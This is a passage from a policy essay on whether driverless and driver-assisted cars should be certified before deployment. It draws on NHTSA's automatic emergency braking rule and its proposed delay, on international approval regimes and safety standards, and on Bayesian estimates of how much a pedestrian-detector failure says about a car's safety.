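Congress ordered a rule on automatic braking in November 2021, and NHTSA issued Standard 127 in May 2024. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* estimates that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of about $354 million. The agency first proposed giving manufacturers three years to comply, and four for some of the pedestrian tests in darkness, but the final rule gives them five years for all requirements.

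NHTSA expected most cars to comply through better software and only about 5 per cent to need an added radar.

Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass if it avoided the dummy in, for example, five of seven runs. NHTSA (2024) refused both requests. The second would have weakened the standard considerably. A car that hits the dummy in one run out of five has an 85 per cent chance of avoiding it in at least five of seven independent runs, but only a 21 per cent chance of avoiding it in all seven.

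The industry's main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, objected that no car in NHTSA's 2020 research had met every requirement. In 2023, only one car avoided the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, though not on every run of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that the law lets it set standards that force carmakers to develop new technology, and that cars were improving quickly.

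The Alliance challenged the rule in a federal appeals court on 17 January 2025. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the court put the case on hold that February after the new administration asked for time to review the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small makers from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 deadline remains law unless the agency issues a final rule, although the title of its announcement uses the word "extends". The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The proposal would also add a way to check that a braking system can detect its own malfunctions. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez,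 2026) reports that a road-safety group calls the delay unnecessary.

Buyers may get some of this information sooner. NHTSA plans to give separate checkmarks for pedestrian braking by day and by night from model year 2027, according to its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025). A car without the night checkmark can still be sold.

### Approval before use elsewhere

United Nations vehicle regulations use type approval, in which a national authority examines a vehicle type before sale and other countries that apply the regulation accept the result. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must still avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h. The maker also needs a strategy, such as slowing the car or preventing the system from switching on, for conditions that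 shorten the sensors' range. The regulation specifies no light levels or postures for the pedestrian requirement.

A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving systems in general, including driverless cars. The responsible working party agreed a draft in January 2026 and sent it to a vote planned for June. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of how the maker manages safety, track and road tests, and monitoring after release. It requires the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, so the maker and the authority must decide which combinations of light and posture to examine.

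The European Union has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. National authorities approve the vehicles, and the original regulation allowed up to 1,500 of each type a year. Makers must describe the conditions in which the system works, including the time of day and the light intensity. The system must respond to pedestrians, among other things, but the regulation doesn't list postures.

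The EU rules give an indicative target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing through driving alone that a system meets this target would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. An authority therefore has to rely mostly on the maker's analysis and selected tests.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary decides whether to authorise a vehicle to drive itself. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with earlier permits for pilot taxi services. A vehicle is judged by the places and circumstances in which it is meant to drive itself, which could include unlit roads at night, but the Act doesn't mention lighting, posture or camera position.

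China examines vehicles individually under a pilot scheme that began in 2023. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars, one for traffic jams at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other for up to 80 km/h in Beijing, both on specified roads. Cities issue separate permits for driverless taxis. The national scheme uses operating conditions that the maker defines and tests, so whether it covers darkness depends on the application.

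UN and EU rules cover camera position indirectly, because each approval applies to a particular design. A maker that moved the cameras enough to affect performance would normally have to go back to the approval authority. This is useful because some research detectors performed badly when their cameras were displaced, but it doesn't ensure that anyone tests the new position at night.

### What the technical standards ask

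Three voluntary standards deal more directly with known weaknesses. Suppose a maker learns that its detector often misses people lying on unlit roads.

ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. The maker would record the combination of darkness and posture as a triggering condition, then estimate how often cars will meet it and how much harm could follow. If the risk is unreasonable, the maker has to reduce it, for example by adding a thermal camera, retraining the detector, lowering the speed or narrowing the operational design domain, and then test again. The maker also has to search for dangerous conditions it doesn't yet know about.

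Narrowing the car's operating domain would help with darkness but not with unusual postures, because the car would have to detect a person to determine that the person's posture was outside the domain.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar reasoning to machine learning. The maker turns the hazard into a requirement for the model, such as a maximum miss rate for people lying down within 40 metres. The maker then has to show that the training and test data adequately cover people lying down. A high average score on standing pedestrians would not meet that requirement.

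UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole driverless vehicle and an independent assessment of that case. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the maker must address each one or explain why it does not apply. The maker must also choose measurements, such as the number of late detections at night, that would reveal a false assumption after release.

None of the three specifies a maximum miss rate. They make it hard for a diligent maker to ignore a weakness it has found, but two makers could follow the same standard and accept different levels of risk.

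| Regime | Who decides | Evidence | Light | Posture and camera viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US self-certification today | Maker; NHTSA can check later | Maker's own data | No pedestrian-detection test | No pedestrian-detection test |
| Standard 127, from 2029 (2031 proposed) | Maker; NHTSA can check later | Must be able to pass track tests | Bright daylight and near-darkness | Upright dummies only; cameras as fitted |
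| UN Regulation 157 | National authority | Documents, audit and tests | Strategy for poor visibility | Crossing pedestrian; no list of postures; cameras as approved |
| EU rules of 2022 | National authority | Documents, audit and tests | Maker declares limits | No list of postures; cameras as approved |
| UK Act of 2024, not yet fully in force | Transport secretary | Assessment against safety principles | Depends on intended use | Not named |
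| China's pilot scheme | National ministries | Maker's and official tests | Depends on declared conditions | Depends on the application |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Maker; independent assessor for UL 4600 | Hazard analysis, data and safety case | If identified as a hazard | If identified as a hazard |

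## Do the failures justify certification before deployment?

Detector failures are a good reason to test whole cars in the dark, and with people in unusual postures, before they carry the public. The failures give little reason to certify a detector by itself, because safe cars probably contain fallible detectors too. How strict the tests should be depends largely on how long they would take and how many unsafe cars makers would otherwise release.

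### Three proposals

"Certification" can mean at least three things. One is certifying the perception system. An authority might require a car's sensors and software to detect 99.9 per cent of pedestrians within 40 metres on an unlit road, regardless of how the car then responded. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, suggests something close to this in *CR comments to NHTSA on the notice of proposed rulemaking*. NHTSA has proposed dropping its rules on windscreen wipers and defrosters for driverless cars without manual controls. Consumer Reports finds this reasonable but points out that sensors also have to cope with rain, frost and dirt, so it wants objective federal requirements for perception.

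Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026), an alliance of safety groups and insurers, wants Congress to require a "vision test" for driverless cars. The test would check whether a car detects people and objects and whether it responds to them. Advocates and its allies set out the idea in their "AV Tenets", and Smart Cities Dive described it at the time as a test to guarantee proper detection on all roads and in all weather. No car or human driver could pass such a test, so a workable version would need limits.

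Another proposal is to certify how the whole car behaves in set conditions, as Standard 127 will do for emergency braking. NHTSA requires only that the car not touch the test dummy, and does not prescribe when or how hard it must brake. A car with a mediocre camera could therefore pass if it had a good radar.

A regulator could instead approve a safety case and then check it against what happens on the road. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued for safety cases. Under his proposal, a maker would have to justify each departure from existing standards, so only unconventional designs would need extra work.

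A bill called the SELF DRIVE Act would move partway toward certification before deployment. It would require makers of automated driving systems to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that makers would not have to submit their safety cases routinely, according to Smart Cities Dive's coverage of the hearing. Without routine submission, nobody outside the company might read a safety case, which would make it a weak form of certification.

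Federal law also makes it harder to base a standard on a structured argument about acceptable risk than on a track test. Sidley notes that federal standards must "be stated in objective terms", which usually means precise numbers, and that courts enforce this strictly.

A regulator could combine these approaches. Vincent (2021), a former chief counsel of NHTSA writing with Intel's support, recommends performance standards, standards for the maker's own processes, and prompt correction of faults. American states generally combine an eye test with a road test for human drivers. The eye test excludes people who can't see well enough, but it doesn't replace the road test.

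### What a failure study proves

If a study finds one clearly visible pedestrian whom a detector misses, that refutes the claim that the detector finds everyone, even if the detector's average score is high. It also refutes any argument that relies on that claim, such as "the system is robust to lighting, so we need not test it at night".

A study of the detector's failures does not give a rate of harm. As an invented example, suppose a car meets someone in its path on a dark road once in 10,000 miles, the camera detector misses that person for too long one time in 1,000, and the other sensors also fail in one in ten of those cases. The car would then hit someone once in 100 million miles. A car without the other sensors would hit someone once in 10 million miles, but the study would report the same result for both cars.

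### How much should one failure change the odds?

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a failure says about a car's safety:

odds of safe after the finding = odds before × P(finding | safe) / P(finding | unsafe)

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of safe cars and 95 per cent of unsafe ones have a detector that fails under some new lighting or object pose. Someone who thinks a car has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and then learns that its detector fails in this way, should lower that estimate only to about 46 per cent, since the odds that the car is safe are now 0.80 to 0.95.

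Suppose that 5 per cent of safe cars and 60 per cent of unsafe ones hit a dummy in a whole-car test. If a car hits the dummy, the same person should move to odds of 0.05 to 0.60 that it is safe, a probability of about 8 per cent. The table shows the results for 100 safe cars and 100 unsafe ones.

| Finding | Safe cars | Unsafe cars | Chance that such a car is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector failure | 80 | 95 | 46% |
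| No detector failure | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Whole-car failure | 5 | 60 | 8% |
| No whole-car failure | 95 | 40 | 70% |

Detector failures are weak evidence about a car's safety here because they are so common. Every detector in the night-time studies got worse after dark, so finding another that does barely helps to tell safe cars from unsafe ones. The effect of a failure also depends on how sure someone was beforehand. A person who was 95 per cent sure that a car was safe would still be 94 per cent sure after the detector failure, but only 61 per cent sure after the whole-car failure.

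Finding no detector failures would be quite informative, at 80 per cent, but only after a thorough search, because a maker that barely looked would also find none.

Some detector failures are much stronger evidence than others that a car is unsafe. If a detector repeatedly missed a standing adult 20 metres away in daylight, and this happened in 1 per cent of safe cars and 40 per cent of unsafe ones, the chance that the car was safe would fall from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. The strength of the evidence depends on how much rarer the failure is among safe cars than unsafe ones, and a research paper on a stand-alone detector can't establish that.

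### Foreseeable failures

Driverless-car makers know that people fall over, wear reflective clothing and walk along unlit roads. A dummy on a test track can expose in one evening a failure that might take 100 million miles to appear in crash records. Koopman (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety at the expense of other road users. He also said, in SAE Update (2023), that the United States had "no credible regulatory oversight" of driverless cars before deployment.

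Makers face consequences after deployment. NHTSA can seek a recall, and it says a manufacturer's good intentions are no defence. Brad Templeton, who writes about driverless cars, argues that self-certification adds to this pressure because a maker that has declared its car tested and compliant is easier to hold to account in court than one that has declared nothing.

These incentives are real, but they usually take effect slowly and after somebody has been hurt. NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility since October 2024, which is a long time to wait when a maker could have found the failure in an evening.

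### Bystanders who did not consent

Unlike its passengers, people crossing in front of a driverless car have not chosen to be exposed to its risks. Speaking as president of Advocates, Catherine Chase called road users "unknowing and unwitting participants" in the testing of experimental technology (*Statement of Catherine Chase*, 2022).

There is also an economic argument, because buyers have less reason to pay for a feature that protects someone else. NHTSA made a similar point in its 2024 braking rule, which is an exhibit to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025). Years after NHTSA added a test for braking behind other vehicles to its rating programme, about 65 per cent of new vehicles met it. The agency was not sure that braking for pedestrians would become even that common, because it protects people outside the car.

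However, pedestrians never consented to human drivers either. If a driverless car injures fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, keeping it off the road exposes them to more danger, also without their consent. This reply is strong in Waymo's case, because its record shows 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

The case against requiring certification is weaker if the safety benefit is uneven. In his talk *Autonomous Vehicle State Policy Issues* (2023), Koopman asks for cars that are as safe as a human driver on average and avoid transferring risk to vulnerable people. Suppose human drivers kill 100 pedestrians a year in some region, two of them in wheelchairs, and driverless cars would kill 30, six of them in wheelchairs. Pedestrian deaths would fall by 70 per cent, but the risk to wheelchair users would triple. Wheelchair users could reasonably object, and a track test with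 a wheelchair dummy could cheaply check for the problem.

### Harms too rare to learn from quickly

The safest driverless fleet has driven too few miles to rule out severe faults in rare situations. In a certification test, an examiner can stage these situations without relying on accident statistics, for example by putting a dummy on a dark road and checking whether the car stops.

Testing before deployment works only for situations that somebody has thought of. Nobody would have listed a construction worker as a hazard for SMIRK's check on unfamiliar inputs, but the check rejected that figure far more often than the other test figures. Monitoring a fleet can reveal such unexpected failures. Testing and monitoring therefore catch different faults, and neither is a good substitute for the other.

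### Misleading scores and tuning to the test

Opponents of certification can fairly say that component scores mislead. A maker can improve a detector's miss rate by lowering its detection threshold. Certifying Uber's sensors would not have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, whom the radar detected in time.

This objection defeats a rule based on a detector score alone. It is much weaker against a whole-car test, which can also be tied to actual harm. NHTSA estimated that letting cars touch the test dummy at up to 10 km/h, as carmakers had asked, would result in an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death a year. No comparable calculation exists for a one-point change in average precision.

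Whole-car tests also have a problem, because makers design cars to pass them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that NHTSA's 2023 results did not show the braking rule to be practicable, because makers had designed the tested cars only to meet a voluntary commitment from 2016. That commitment covered low speeds, but NHTSA says the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur above 40 km/h.

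Tuning makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. In the example above, a clean whole-car test raised the chance that a car was safe from 50 to 70 per cent. If tuning let 99 per cent of safe cars and 90 per cent of unsafe ones pass, a pass would raise that chance from 50 to only 52 per cent.

The remedy is to make the test hard enough to predict that the easiest way to pass is to build a car that stops for people. NHTSA could randomize the clothing, posture and street lighting, as well as the speed. The Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act, a bill that Advocates supports, would require braking systems to detect cyclists and motorcyclists by day and in low light, across a range of skin tones, clothing and protective gear.

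### Will cars brake for nothing?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's main complaint about the braking rule is that carmakers will pass it by making cars oversensitive. In the group's *Statement on NHTSA’s Rejection of Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2024), its president, John Bozzella, called the decision "wrong on the science". The group predicted aggressive, erratic braking. It had also simulated one test, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind parked cars, and calculated that a car must respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid contact. A human driver following behind can't react that fast. Volkswagen added that pedestrians sometimes change course on their own, so early braking will often be unnecessary.

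NHTSA replied that the simulation shows what could happen after a false alarm, not that the rule would cause more of them. It put the rule's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs, so they would still exceed the costs if the rule caused some extra rear-end crashes. But it conceded that it had too little data to say how often false braking happens, and assumed that the rate would stay the same.

Neither side has measured what they disagree about. The mechanism the Alliance proposes is plausible, and running the standard's two false-braking tests at night as well as by day would be a cheap way to check for it.

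NHTSA said it would deal with other false alarms through its power to order recalls, because an investigation, unlike a fixed standard, can consider the circumstances of each case. The Alliance thought it unfair to punish manufacturers for a side effect of complying. Still, the agency in effect admitted that a fixed test needs to be backed by monitoring.

### When delay costs lives

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that driverless cars should eventually face federal performance standards, but they disagree over whether deployment should wait for those standards. Speaking for the Alliance in *Written Testimony of Hilary Cain*, Cain (2026) supported the SELF DRIVE Act partly because it would collect data for future standards "that are needed". NHTSA announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that it was speeding up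 work on the first such standards while letting Zoox put its taxis into commercial service.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before deployment. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposes the SELF DRIVE Act because it contains no new minimum standards and would override state laws before federal rules exist. Developers want to proceed under existing law or under a national framework that replaces the patchwork of state rules. Owens (2025) argues for proceeding under existing law in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*. He is chief legal officer of the driverless-car company Nuro and a former acting head of NHTSA, but wrote in a personal capacity. *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, given on behalf of the developers' trade association, argues for a federal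 framework, partly to keep the American lead over China.

Cain gives adaptive driving beams as an example of delay. These headlamps light more of the road at night without dazzling other drivers. Congress told NHTSA to base its rule for them on an existing industry standard, but Cain says the agency's rule still keeps American drivers from getting lamps that drivers overseas have used for years. If she is right, a safety regulation has left pedestrians harder to see.

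A simple model shows when delay does more harm than good. Suppose that over the distance a new fleet drives in a year, human drivers would cause 10 deaths, a safe driverless design would cause 5, and an unsafe one would cause 20. The table reuses the invented pass rates from the Bayesian example, on the assumption that a design that fails stays off the road.

| Policy | Safe designs allowed | Unsafe designs allowed | Lives saved per design a year, if 80% are safe | The same, if 50% are safe |
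|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100% | 100% | 2.00 | −2.50 |
| No detector failure allowed | 20% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| No whole-car failure allowed | 95% | 40% | 3.00 | 0.38 |

If most designs are safe, banning every car with a detector failure is worse than having no test, even if the test takes no time, because it keeps so many safe cars off the road. The whole-car test is better than no test if it is quick. Of the three lives saved each year with this test, one is saved because of it, so a four-month delay would cancel the first year's gain. If an unsafe car would otherwise stay in service for three years before anyone noticed, a delay of up to a year would be worthwhile.

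If only half of the designs are safe, releasing them all untested leads to deaths, and either test is an improvement. Much of the quarrel between developers and safety groups seems to be about what share of designs are safe to begin with. Koopman told Congress in 2023 that the technology could need another 5 years to mature, or perhaps 25. Waymo's record since then is a strong reason to be more confident in Waymo, but not in a company that has yet to drive a million miles without a human on board. A long wait is therefore easier to justify for a newcomer than for a company with a good record.

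The model leaves out repairs. Including them would strengthen the case for testing, since a maker whose car fails can fix it and try again. The model also leaves out gradual release. Starting with 50 cars instead of 5,000 limits the harm from an unsafe design without delaying the first ride.

In the poll that Advocates commissioned in March 2026, 76 per cent of 2,023 adults supported a vision test for driverless cars. That is a reason for politicians to take the idea seriously, but respondents had no way of knowing whether such a test could distinguish safe cars from unsafe ones.

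### Software that changes after approval

Cain describes modern vehicles as "software-defined products" that need agile regulation. A car certified in March could be running a different perception network by June, so its certificate would be out of date unless the authority also approved updates. But requiring full approval for every update would delay the ones that fix night-time failures.

A regulator could decide whether an update needs new track tests based on what it changes. A new network for detecting pedestrians could require repeating the tests, while a new map colour would not. Makers could also run every version overnight through a library of recorded and simulated cases, including each situation that earlier versions failed. This would catch old faults that come back, though not entirely new ones.

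A safety case's clearest advantage here is that engineers can compare its assumptions with new data after every update. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, observe that each publicised incident erodes confidence in the industry. Another post on the same blog explains why one incident need not refute a safety case. If the case allows for one serious incident in 100 million miles, a fleet has a 39 per cent chance of at least one in its first 50 million. The chance of three or more is only 1.4 per cent, so that many would give the company good reason to conclude that its argument was wrong.

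The approach depends on who sets the allowance and who checks the data. In *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Koopman calls this the leading ethical issue and writes that "safe enough" is not a single number. A company that chooses its own allowance, counts its own incidents and keeps the data private faces little accountability. In *Debunking AV Industry Positions on Standards and Regulations*, Koopman sums up the industry's attitude as "Trust us, we know what's best" and accuses companies of trying to avoid even their own safety standards.

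### The same night results, used both ways

Poor braking in the dark was one of the main reasons for the pedestrian rule. In its 2023 proposal, NHTSA called performance in darkness "highly important". In November 2026, the agency cited trouble in low light and at high speed as a reason to give carmakers two more years.

The two uses are compatible. If cars often hit pedestrians at night, a rule that prevents this would save many lives, and the same failures show that makers have a lot of work to do. The case for certification before deployment depends on whether makers would do that work without a deadline.

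In 2024 NHTSA was confident that a deadline would help, and it had some evidence. In an IIHS test in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h, the share that avoided a collision in every run rose from 10 to 56 per cent in one model year. In NHTSA's 2023 research, one car that cost less than the average new car avoided the dummy in every pedestrian test. An IIHS official quoted by Carrier Management (2024) thought carmakers could comply in far less than five years.

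In 2024, NHTSA called the risk of false braking speculative. Two years later, it asked the public for data on that risk. The request is fair, but the agency proposed the delay before it had the data.

In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president called the two-year delay of the automatic braking rule "particularly confounding" because the same department is fast-tracking driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. The comparison works best for driverless cars that use only cameras, because a taxi with several lidars can perform well at night even if a family car with one camera does not. In his *National AV Safety Forum* speech, Morrison described the agency's approach to driverless cars as "deliberative urgency", a description that does not fit the delay for ordinary cars well.

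NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year once every car complied. If the fleet stays the same size, one model year of compliant cars would save roughly that many lives over its lifetime. Postponing the rule by two model years could therefore lead to about 720 more deaths, spread over the cars' lifetimes. The true figure would be lower if many makers comply early anyway, or if a rushed rule caused crashes through false braking.

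Makers have one good argument for more time. The Alliance pointed to NHTSA research in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds at speeds up to 40 km/h. A car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 metres in that time, more than the 1.1 metres the Honda Accord had to spare in one of its successful night-time stops. Since a car must never touch the dummy, makers need a larger margin than a single successful run requires.

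NHTSA could settle much of this by publishing its 2025 results for each model. If one affordable car reliably passes the night tests, its competitors probably need a deadline more than extra time. If none does, the case for waiting is much stronger.
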